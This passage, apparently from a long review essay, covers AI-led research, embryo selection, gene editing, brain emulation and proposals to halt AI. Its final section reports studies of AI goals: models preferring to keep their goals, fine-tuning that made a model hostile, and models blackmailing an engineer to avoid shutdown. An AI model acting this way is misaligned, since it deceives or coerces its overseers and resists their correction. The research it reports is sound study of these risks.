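A table with 20 rows gives about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications for a table of this size, and in general about $n^3$ steps for $n$ rows. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, since no fixed power of $n$ is enough steps for every table. Both companies supplied versions of the proofs that a computer can check line by line. Lance Fortnow, who works in the field, called the finding "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

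Mathematicians had been working on this problem for more than four decades, with computers on their desks. No enhanced human or robot helped solve it.

AI has also moved into the research that produces AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. A straight line through those two points would reach 100 per cent early in 2028, but later gains may be slower because companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

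AI has made similar progress in ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the launch of a model that has since been replaced, reported that the model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer and took roughly 40 minutes a task. The previous model had scored 65.7 per cent and taken about 75 minutes. The tasks listed at the launch include filling in forms, searching for information and plotting data, much the same clerical work that took up 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time in 1957.

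By contrast, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Epoch took the tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

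A machine can settle a famous problem in mathematics and still fall short as a junior analyst, again because a proof is easier to check than a report. A proof is either valid or not, so a system can keep trying until a checker accepts one. No program can check whether a report has picked out what matters, so the system has to judge this itself, and Epoch's results suggest that its judgement is still weaker than its ability to produce the work.

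### Licklider's interim

Licklider predicted an interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together, and it did take place. If it began in the early 1960s, when users could first share a large computer and get answers while they were still thinking, it has lasted more than 60 years, four times the 15 he planned for. It also took roughly the form he described. The first detection of gravitational waves, in 2015, required both physicists, who chose the question and designed the instrument, and computers, which compared its readings with a huge library of predicted signals.

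Whether the stage of human and machine teams is ending depends on the field. A reasonable test is whether adding a person to a good machine still improves the result. By that test, the stage ended in chess about a decade ago, and it has ended for many well-defined decisions where the AI is the stronger partner. In stock control it was still going on in 2026. In plumbing and nursing it has barely begun, because the machines still need someone to steer their hands.

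In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the word "centaur" for a software engineer working with AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that he expected the phase to be "very brief" and cited chess as the precedent. Chess is an encouraging precedent for AI developers because it has fixed rules and a definite result. Programming is similar in some ways, since a program can be run and tested, but people still have to decide what it is for. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research is better evidence than the analogy, and it suggests that the interim is ending in that line of work. Epoch's study suggests that it isn't over, and that people will be needed longest to choose the questions and judge the answers, two of the jobs Licklider gave them.

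AI research matters more than the other fields for the claim about order, because Good's explosion begins when machines can design better machines, even if they can't yet nurse a patient or empty a dishwasher. If people have nothing left to contribute to AI research within the next few years, brain implants will still only restore lost abilities at that point, and robots will still struggle in kitchens. The people in Licklider's partnership will then have been ordinary people throughout. The stronger version of the claim, in which enhanced beings come first and posthumans grow out of them, would then have to rely on a method of enhancement that works much faster than any tried so far.

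## 2014 to 2026: genes, brain emulation and the proposal to enhance humans first

Choosing among embryos needs less new technology than any other way of producing enhanced humans, because fertility clinics already carry out most of the steps. Doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a dish and let the embryos grow for several days. A technician removes a few cells from each embryo so a laboratory can read its DNA. No single gene has much influence on intelligence, so the laboratory calculates a polygenic score. This adds up a very large number of small genetic differences, each weighted by how closely it tracked test results or years of schooling in earlier studies of many thousands of people. The doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb, and if no pregnancy follows, they try the next highest.

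### What choosing an embryo can gain

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated what this could achieve with a perfect score. A couple's possible children inherit different genes, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed that these differences have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the couple's average, of 7.5 IQ points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain

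$$1.54 \times 7.5 \approx 11.5 \text{ IQ points.}$$

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses the calculation, equates this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Each extra embryo adds less. The best of 100 would gain 18.8 points, and the best of 1,000 would gain 24.3.

No perfect score exists. Half of a population's genetic variation lies within families, so a spread of 7.5 points among siblings implies that genes account for $2 \times 7.5^2 / 15^2$, or 50 per cent, of the variation in IQ. Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, reported in 2025 that its score explained 16 per cent, according to Kirkegaard, in *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic article about the technology. The gain depends on the square root of the share explained, a rule that came up in a 2013 discussion, *New article on in vitro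 iterated embryo selection*. With Herasight's score the best of ten embryos would therefore gain

$$11.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{0.50}} \approx 6.5 \text{ IQ points.}$$

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. Scores for intelligence often do worse within families, because they partly reflect the advantages of growing up in a particular home, which siblings share. A critic of the industry estimates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the best possible gain from ten embryos is about 6 points, and gives 4.9 per cent as the accuracy of an earlier score for IQ. With that accuracy, the formula gives a gain of 3.6 points.

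Individual results also vary widely around the average because of luck. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a 2019 test on 28 real families with grown children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Seven is better than chance, because the families had almost ten children each, but parents who paid for a tall child would often have been disappointed.

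Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen puts the typical number at about five, which would cut the gain from Herasight's score to just under 5 points. Some embryos also fail to survive freezing or to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. Branwen modelled these losses using records from two groups of patients. For a 2016 score with an expected gain of 3 points from ten embryos, the losses would have reduced the gain to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

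Herasight's standard service costs $50,000, and a commenter on *The practical guide to superbabies* puts its health-only version, which leaves out IQ, at $20,000. In 2025 its rival Nucleus Genomics began selling a cheaper service that included IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly discusses why few parents choose an embryo by its IQ score alone. They also care about disease, and the embryo that scores best on one measure is seldom best on the others.

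A gain of 6.5 IQ points would matter more at the top of the range than in the middle. On a bell curve, about 14 people in every 10,000 have an IQ above 145. If 10,000 couples of average intelligence each had a child who gained the full 6.5 points, about 51 of the children would exceed 145. That is nearly four times as many, but fewer than 40 extra people. By the same curve, roughly 175,000 children with IQs above 145 are born worldwide every year without embryo selection. Embryo selection in its present form won't produce a new kind of being, though it can help a family have a somewhat brighter child.

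### Several generations in a dish

Much larger gains would require repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom describe iterated embryo selection, which would fit many generations into the time one child takes to grow up. Laboratory staff would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs within about six months. They would combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos and repeat the process. Only the last generation would be born. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the same idea *In vitro eugenics*. A participant in the 2013 discussion traced it to a 1998 paper on animal breeding by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher.

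Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations would add less than 65 IQ points, and doing so for ten generations less than 130. These are upper limits because the returns diminish as the embryos come to share the useful variants, leaving fewer differences to select for.

A gain of 130 points would take an average person to 230, which could not be an ordinary IQ score because IQ compares a person with other people. On a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 195, so testers would have nobody to compare with someone at 230. But the estimate suggests abilities beyond any human's. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Such people would be posthuman by Bostrom's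 definition.

The physicist Stephen Hsu had speculated about gains of 30 to 40 standard deviations in intelligence, citing how much breeders had raised milk yields. In the 2013 discussion, Shulman warned against expecting gains that large. Genes whose effects add up near the normal range may not keep adding up far outside it. Breeding farm animals for abnormal amounts of milk or meat has also weakened traits they would need in the wild, and he thought those yields might have been easier to raise than intelligence is.

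The method doesn't yet work in humans. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first human birth from such cells by 2033. Completing ten generations reliably would be much harder than producing one birth, because damage to the cells could accumulate from round to round.

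### Editing genes instead of choosing them

Gene editing could in principle make the same changes in one step, by rewriting the DNA of a single embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium.

He had targeted a single gene. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled what might happen if doctors could edit ten at once. They took the variants most strongly linked to each of five diseases, assumed those variants cause the disease, and calculated the lifetime risk for people with the safer versions.

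| Disease | Risk without editing | Risk after ten edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The effects on diabetes and heart disease are so large because some protective variants are rare, so almost everyone would benefit from the edit. The effect on depression is much smaller. Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, but its known common variants are also weak. According to their paper, a single variant typically shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would therefore take around 100 successful changes of this size.

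The model also depends on knowing which variants cause a disease and which only sit near one that does. If the two most important edits for heart disease targeted the wrong variants, the predicted reduction in risk would fall from about 32-fold to under 10-fold. An edit can also hit the wrong place in the genome, and a variant that protects against one illness may raise the risk of another. Visscher and colleagues thought editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years.

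Other scientists argued in reply, in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) in the same issue of *Nature*, that the risks were considerable and the benefits uncertain. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* points out that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit the procedure. Even so, in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease.

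### How far brain emulation has come

A successful emulation would skip childhood, since it could start as a copy of a trained adult. But the largest brain whose wiring scientists have completely mapped so far is an adult fruit fly's, which the FlyWire consortium published in 2024. It has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 620,000 times as many.

A map of the wiring also doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but it has not been enough to emulate the worm. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies lack of data as the main bottleneck, ahead of computers and algorithms, and notes that nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in any organism's brain. Its contributors thought faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within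 a decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

The cost of mapping larger brains is discouraging. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Having people check the automated tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At the same price per neuron, checking a human brain would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

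Nobody will pay that much, so software has to take over the checking. Better AI would help with both the checking and the modelling, so emulation will probably come after very capable AI. Hanson expected the reverse order in 1994. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could arrive soon enough to reduce the risks of superintelligence. They probably won't unless somebody slows AI down.

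### The proposal to stop AI and enhance humans first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from trying to build one. They suggest using some of the time gained to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that those people could work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Vinge once expected amplified humans to come first because he thought they would be easier to make, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose that order because they think it would otherwise not happen.

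People at MIRI had discussed the idea for years. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post, described iterated embryo selection as perhaps the only form of amplification, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to change the odds of getting a friendly AI first. The post left open whether it would improve those odds.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, surveys the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. They include altering embryos, editing the genes of adult brains, linking brains electrically, transplanting neural tissue and emulation. He compares them in a table but warns repeatedly that he made up the numbers. The table is useful as a record of one informed person's guesses, and his need to invent the numbers suggests how little anyone knows. In *FAQ*, a post on why he concentrates on methods with large effects,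 he argues that the hard part is finding good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all. Once researchers have that, he thinks they can probably make the effect strong.

His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) asks whether all this would raise or lower the risk of AI destroying humanity. He expects it to lower the risk, but he invites counterarguments and acknowledges that he might convince himself to stop the work.

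The philosopher David Pearce had imagined enhancement without any halt to AI. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expected what he called biohackers to edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use the extra intelligence to make better edits. Narrow AI would simulate each change before they tried it. This is Good's intelligence explosion with people in place of machines. Pearce thought that changing only embryos would spread the gains over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, so his scenario depends on adults who alter themselves.

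In one of his examples, experimenters gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also felt more pain. A person who made the same change might then add a pain-dulling variant of another gene, which could have side effects of its own. As with the patient in Moravec's operation, each change gives the person a reason to make another. Editing an adult's genes also requires reaching a huge number of neurons, and because an adult brain has finished most of its growth, a gene that helps an embryo build a better brain may do little for a forty-year-old.

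### Whether there is time

A couple who chose an embryo in late 2026 could have a child in 2027, who would turn 18 in 2045. After a fairly ordinary education, the child might finish a doctorate at 27, in 2054. A prodigy might finish at 20, in 2047. The more powerful methods would take longer because they still have to be developed. A timeline for them could assume that iterated selection becomes possible in 2033, when forecasters expect the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm, that ten rounds take five years, and that editing many genes arrives on the 30-year schedule given by Visscher and colleagues.

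| Method | First births | Aged 27 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing one embryo from ten | 2027 | 2054 |
| Ten rounds of iterated selection | about 2039 | about 2066 |
| Editing tens or hundreds of variants | about 2055 | about 2082 |

These dates leave no time for testing. A cautious doctor would wait to see how the first children turned out before creating thousands more, which could add another 20 years.

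AI systems already lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. If they could do nearly all of it by 2030, a halt starting then would have to last 24 years for the child born in 2027 to finish a doctorate, and that child's IQ would be only a few points higher than a sibling's. Waiting for the people in the second row would take 36 years. Treaties can last that long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though at least three more countries have tested nuclear weapons since then. A ban on advanced AI would become harder to police as better methods reduced the number of chips a violator needed.

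An effective treatment for adults would remove most of the delay, which makes it the most important method for the plan, but nobody has one that raises a healthy adult's general intelligence by a large amount. Enhancement is therefore too slow to keep ahead of AI at the current pace of AI development. Its supporters mostly accept this, which is why they ask for a halt to that development. The plan depends on that halt, and a halt of several decades would be valuable even if no enhanced person ever contributed anything.

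### Whether human motives are enough

Supporters also hope that enhanced people would care about humanity because they start out human. This is very plausible for simple embryo selection, because the child is someone the same parents could have had by chance, with an ordinary mix of affection, fear and ambition.

The more a method would raise ability, the less reliably it would preserve human motives. Many genes influence several traits at once, so ten rounds of selection for intelligence would change much else about a person, and there would be no living person with the same combination to check it against in advance. An emulation could be edited or selectively copied, which would affect goals in the ways Hanson and Bostrom described.

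Pearce considered unmodified human nature the greatest danger, worse than a rogue AI. He pointed out that men killed more than 100 million people in the 20th century and that their weapons are improving. He wanted people to redesign themselves to feel one another's pain, as people with mirror-touch synaesthesia do. In this rare condition, someone who sees another person get hurt feels it too. He argued that a superintelligence with a full version of this capacity would understand other minds too well to hurt them wantonly.

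That would discourage cruelty, but it would not guarantee good decisions. Someone who feels everyone else's pain may want to avoid people who are suffering, or may be unable to cause pain when it is necessary, as a surgeon must. Pearce concedes that it is unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to continue to exist in our current form. His remedy for human motives might therefore not make present humans any safer.

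Long-term studies of gifted people provide some evidence about how high intelligence affects goals. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of at least 135. In 1947 he and Melita Oden compared the 150 most successful men in the group with the 150 least successful, judged largely by their careers. The two sets had nearly the same childhood IQs but differed much more in persistence, self-confidence and how firmly they worked towards a goal.

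David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on 1,650 people who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at age 13. By about age 50 they had produced 681 patents and more than 7,500 refereed articles. Only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, while others ran companies or practised law. The men and women differed on average in how much time they wanted to spend working and in what they valued in life.

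People with similar abilities pursue quite different goals, at least within the human range, and some of those goals are terrible. Theodore Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16 and earned a doctorate in mathematics before he killed three people with bombs. This variety in goals fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the studies are limited evidence about goal drift. The participants were born with their abilities, so nobody could observe whether becoming more intelligent changed what a person wanted.

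### Who would gain from smarter people

The same studies suggest that it would be hard to raise a generation of AI safety researchers, because most gifted people choose other work. Parents who pay for a clever child cannot choose the child's profession. Some of the enhanced people would probably want to build more powerful AI, which is well-paid and fascinating work for someone good at mathematics.

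MIRI raised this problem in a 2013 post, suggesting that work on making AI capable is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. If so, a world with many more clever researchers might build a dangerous system before anyone had learned to control it. But if safety work is hard to divide, it might benefit most from a few people who are much better at it than anyone today. Which effect is larger depends on whether enhancement produces many moderately gifted people or a few extraordinary ones. A halt would hold back dangerous work while it lasted, but enhanced people who disagreed with it would be unusually good at finding ways around it.

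One way to give safety work an advantage would be to keep enhancement secret and give it only to the people doing that work. That would create the kind of elite that Vinge's reviewer had warned about, chosen by whoever controlled the programme. Everyone else would have to trust that its members' goals were good and would stay good.

An open market could also produce an elite. Branwen estimates that if couples could choose among hundreds of embryos, and only those already having IVF did so, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation. Visscher and colleagues give a health example in which 1 per cent of people have edits that lower their cholesterol by five standard deviations. The population average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, and nearly all of the benefit would stay with the people who had the edits.

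Iterated selection could make the division sharper. Its high fixed costs would encourage laboratories to produce many children from the same few lines. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these children would be less closely related to their parents than usual and more closely related to one another. A large group of relatives, all far more able than anyone else, would also break up the continuum that Bostrom's hope of peace depended on.

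Shulman was more hopeful in the 2013 discussion. He said that children who were adopted, or conceived with donor sperm and eggs, still love the parents who raise them, that more intelligent people tend to be less hostile to foreigners, and that richer and better-educated countries give more foreign aid. Prices may fall, and public opinion may soften. *Iterated embryo selection* lists surveys in which only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of screening embryos for intelligence. Attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and approval then rose sharply. But Shulman's evidence comes from people who still need the rest of society as workers, customers and voters, and Bernal expected that need to weaken as his scientists' power grew.

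## 2022 to 2026: measuring the goals of AI systems as they grow more capable

Nobody has been able to observe whether a person's goals change as that person becomes far more intelligent. Among the candidates for the stage before superintelligent posthumans, only AI systems, which also control robots, have goals that researchers can test as their abilities grow.

Researchers first tested the goals of language models by asking the models about them. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger models more often expressed a wish to gain resources and keep their present goals. But larger models were also more likely to repeat the opinion the user seemed to hold, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model would pursue. Later researchers collected thousands of choices made by models and looked for a pattern.

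### From choices to a scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models keep picking the same letter when they have no clear preference. When the results from both orders are averaged, each option then wins half the time, which counts as indifference.

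They then fitted a utility function, which places every outcome on a single scale. An outcome's position varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

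Suppose the square root equals 1 for every pair, and a model picks less poverty over a top job at Google 84 per cent of the time. The two outcomes are then 1 unit apart, because $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. If the model picks the job over the kayak 69 per cent of the time, those two are half a unit apart. Less poverty is then 1.5 units above the kayak, so the model should pick it over the kayak about 93 per cent of the time. Researchers can check this prediction against choices they left out of the fitting. If the model usually picks the kayak over less poverty, its preferences run in a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller, and no set of positions will fit them.

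Mazeika and colleagues tried this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. The fitted scale also predicted choices better as models became more capable. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

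Some of the preferences were unwelcome. To compare how much a model valued different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives $N$ in each outcome, fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ for each group, and calculated which numbers had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

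Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about goal protection. These ratings are stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues did not claim that the models resisted retraining. More reassuringly, more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. Different companies' models also became more alike in their preferences as they grew, probably because they had learned from much the same text. This fits Heylighen's view that language models absorb values from human writing, although few people would openly defend the models' exchange rates.

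### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

The unequal values placed on lives depend partly on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives in 11 countries with GPT-4o. When they offered four answers, each of which favoured one country, the model again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", the model chose it every time.

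This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a strong ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't show that the model has no leaning. Developers train models to give fair-sounding answers, and a person with a mild prejudice might also choose the neutral answer. The leaning would matter if it affected a decision with no neutral option, such as which of two hospitals gets the last ambulance. Even then, it might depend on the setting, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' rankings of countries shift with the deployment context.

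Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. The preference scales they fitted for seven newer models predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three AI judges compared an entry written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome, without knowing which was which.

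| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---:|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try harder against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could recognize the difference. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the writing. A reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning.

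*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result. It found that models put more effort into tasks they rated as more motivating, and did them better. But a model's rating of a task may partly be a prediction of its performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

Their result makes it unlikely that these preferences work like human desires, at least in writing tasks, but leaves open whether the preferences affect what a model decides to do. A doctor, for example, may treat every patient with equal care and still strongly prefer donating to one charity over another. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

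*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that newer models give more stable answers about risk because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. If so, part of the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found could come from better arithmetic rather than firmer goals.

### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

A model with consistent preferences could still behave erratically when it tries to do something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess", with actions that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

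$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance.

One of the methods Hägele and colleagues used measures error by squared distance. For example, if an AI system is asked a question with two possible answers 30 times, each right answer is scored as (1, 0) and each wrong one as (0, 1), and the error is the squared distance from (1, 0).

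| Right answers out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence. This measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, but not their number or the harm they do.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all far behind the systems of late 2026. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. The tasks included exam questions, 500 software repairs and some of the safety questions that Perez and colleagues wrote. On every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about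 being disconnected.

Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer attempts were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

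Model size had mixed effects on the consistency of errors. On easy questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). On the hardest questions, the share of inconsistent error stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the correct goal before they could pursue it reliably.

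*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It adds that a small network that misses the target for lack of ability does not have a wrong goal. The first two rows of the table show a related problem, because a model that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time counts as more "incoherent". A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The current version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

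According to the same critique, the study assumes that an AI won't hide its real goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that a hidden goal would show up as bias, because the AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody had asked for. That is true only if the test includes a situation in which the AI acts on its hidden goal. In a science exam, the AI would give the right answers, so there would be no errors to analyse.

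The study therefore doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who measured which outcomes a model picks in one-letter answers. Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model's mistakes on tasks with known answers follow a pattern. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a long software repair. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their tasks had well-chosen targets. If developers train a very capable model towards a badly chosen target, it could pursue that target reliably, and most of the remaining error would be bias.

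### Side effects of narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of these questions were hostile.

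According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the change. One plausible explanation is that the training made the model imitate the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a user's program, and who would also say other nasty things.

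This resembles the gambling that dopamine drugs trigger in some Parkinson's patients. Like those patients, the model had not become more intelligent, so its case doesn't show that greater ability changes goals.

### Training for better goals

Developers can also change a model's preferences on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to make the choices a citizens' assembly would make, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A larger model simulated the assembly by playing six citizens with profiles from US census data. The experiment shows that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a target, but real citizens might have chosen a different one.

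In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. This counts against Heylighen's claim that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, although a model might also blackmail someone because it treats blackmail as the expected next step in the story. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

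*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on this work, describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, points out that such training also makes the test less useful as a warning.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked quite different from the test. They taught a model to advise users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. Although only the users faced the dilemma in these examples, the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Because the examples did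 not resemble the test, the model cannot have improved just by memorising the right response to it.

Training on documents worked less well for OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model partway through its development on texts about AIs that behave well or badly. On realistic tests of conversation and independent work, both kinds of text led to similar scores. The two companies used different models, texts and tests, so these results don't show which difference mattered. But both found that training can change scores on one kind of test and barely affect them on another, so a perfect score on the blackmail test is poor evidence that a model will behave well everywhere.

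### From AI systems to other minds

According to the proposal, a being's goals may change as it becomes more capable, but most of this research does not follow a single mind as its capability grows. Mazeika and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes. Betley and Kutasov compared a model before and after training, but the training was not meant to make it more capable.

OpenAI's experiment came closer. Texts about badly behaved AIs made its model behave worse in situations similar to those in the texts, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. So training intended to raise a model's ability can weaken a disposition it acquired earlier. The disposition was bad in this case, but the same training might also weaken a good one. A direct test would measure a model's preferences and behaviour in many settings, train it only to reason better, and then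 measure them again.

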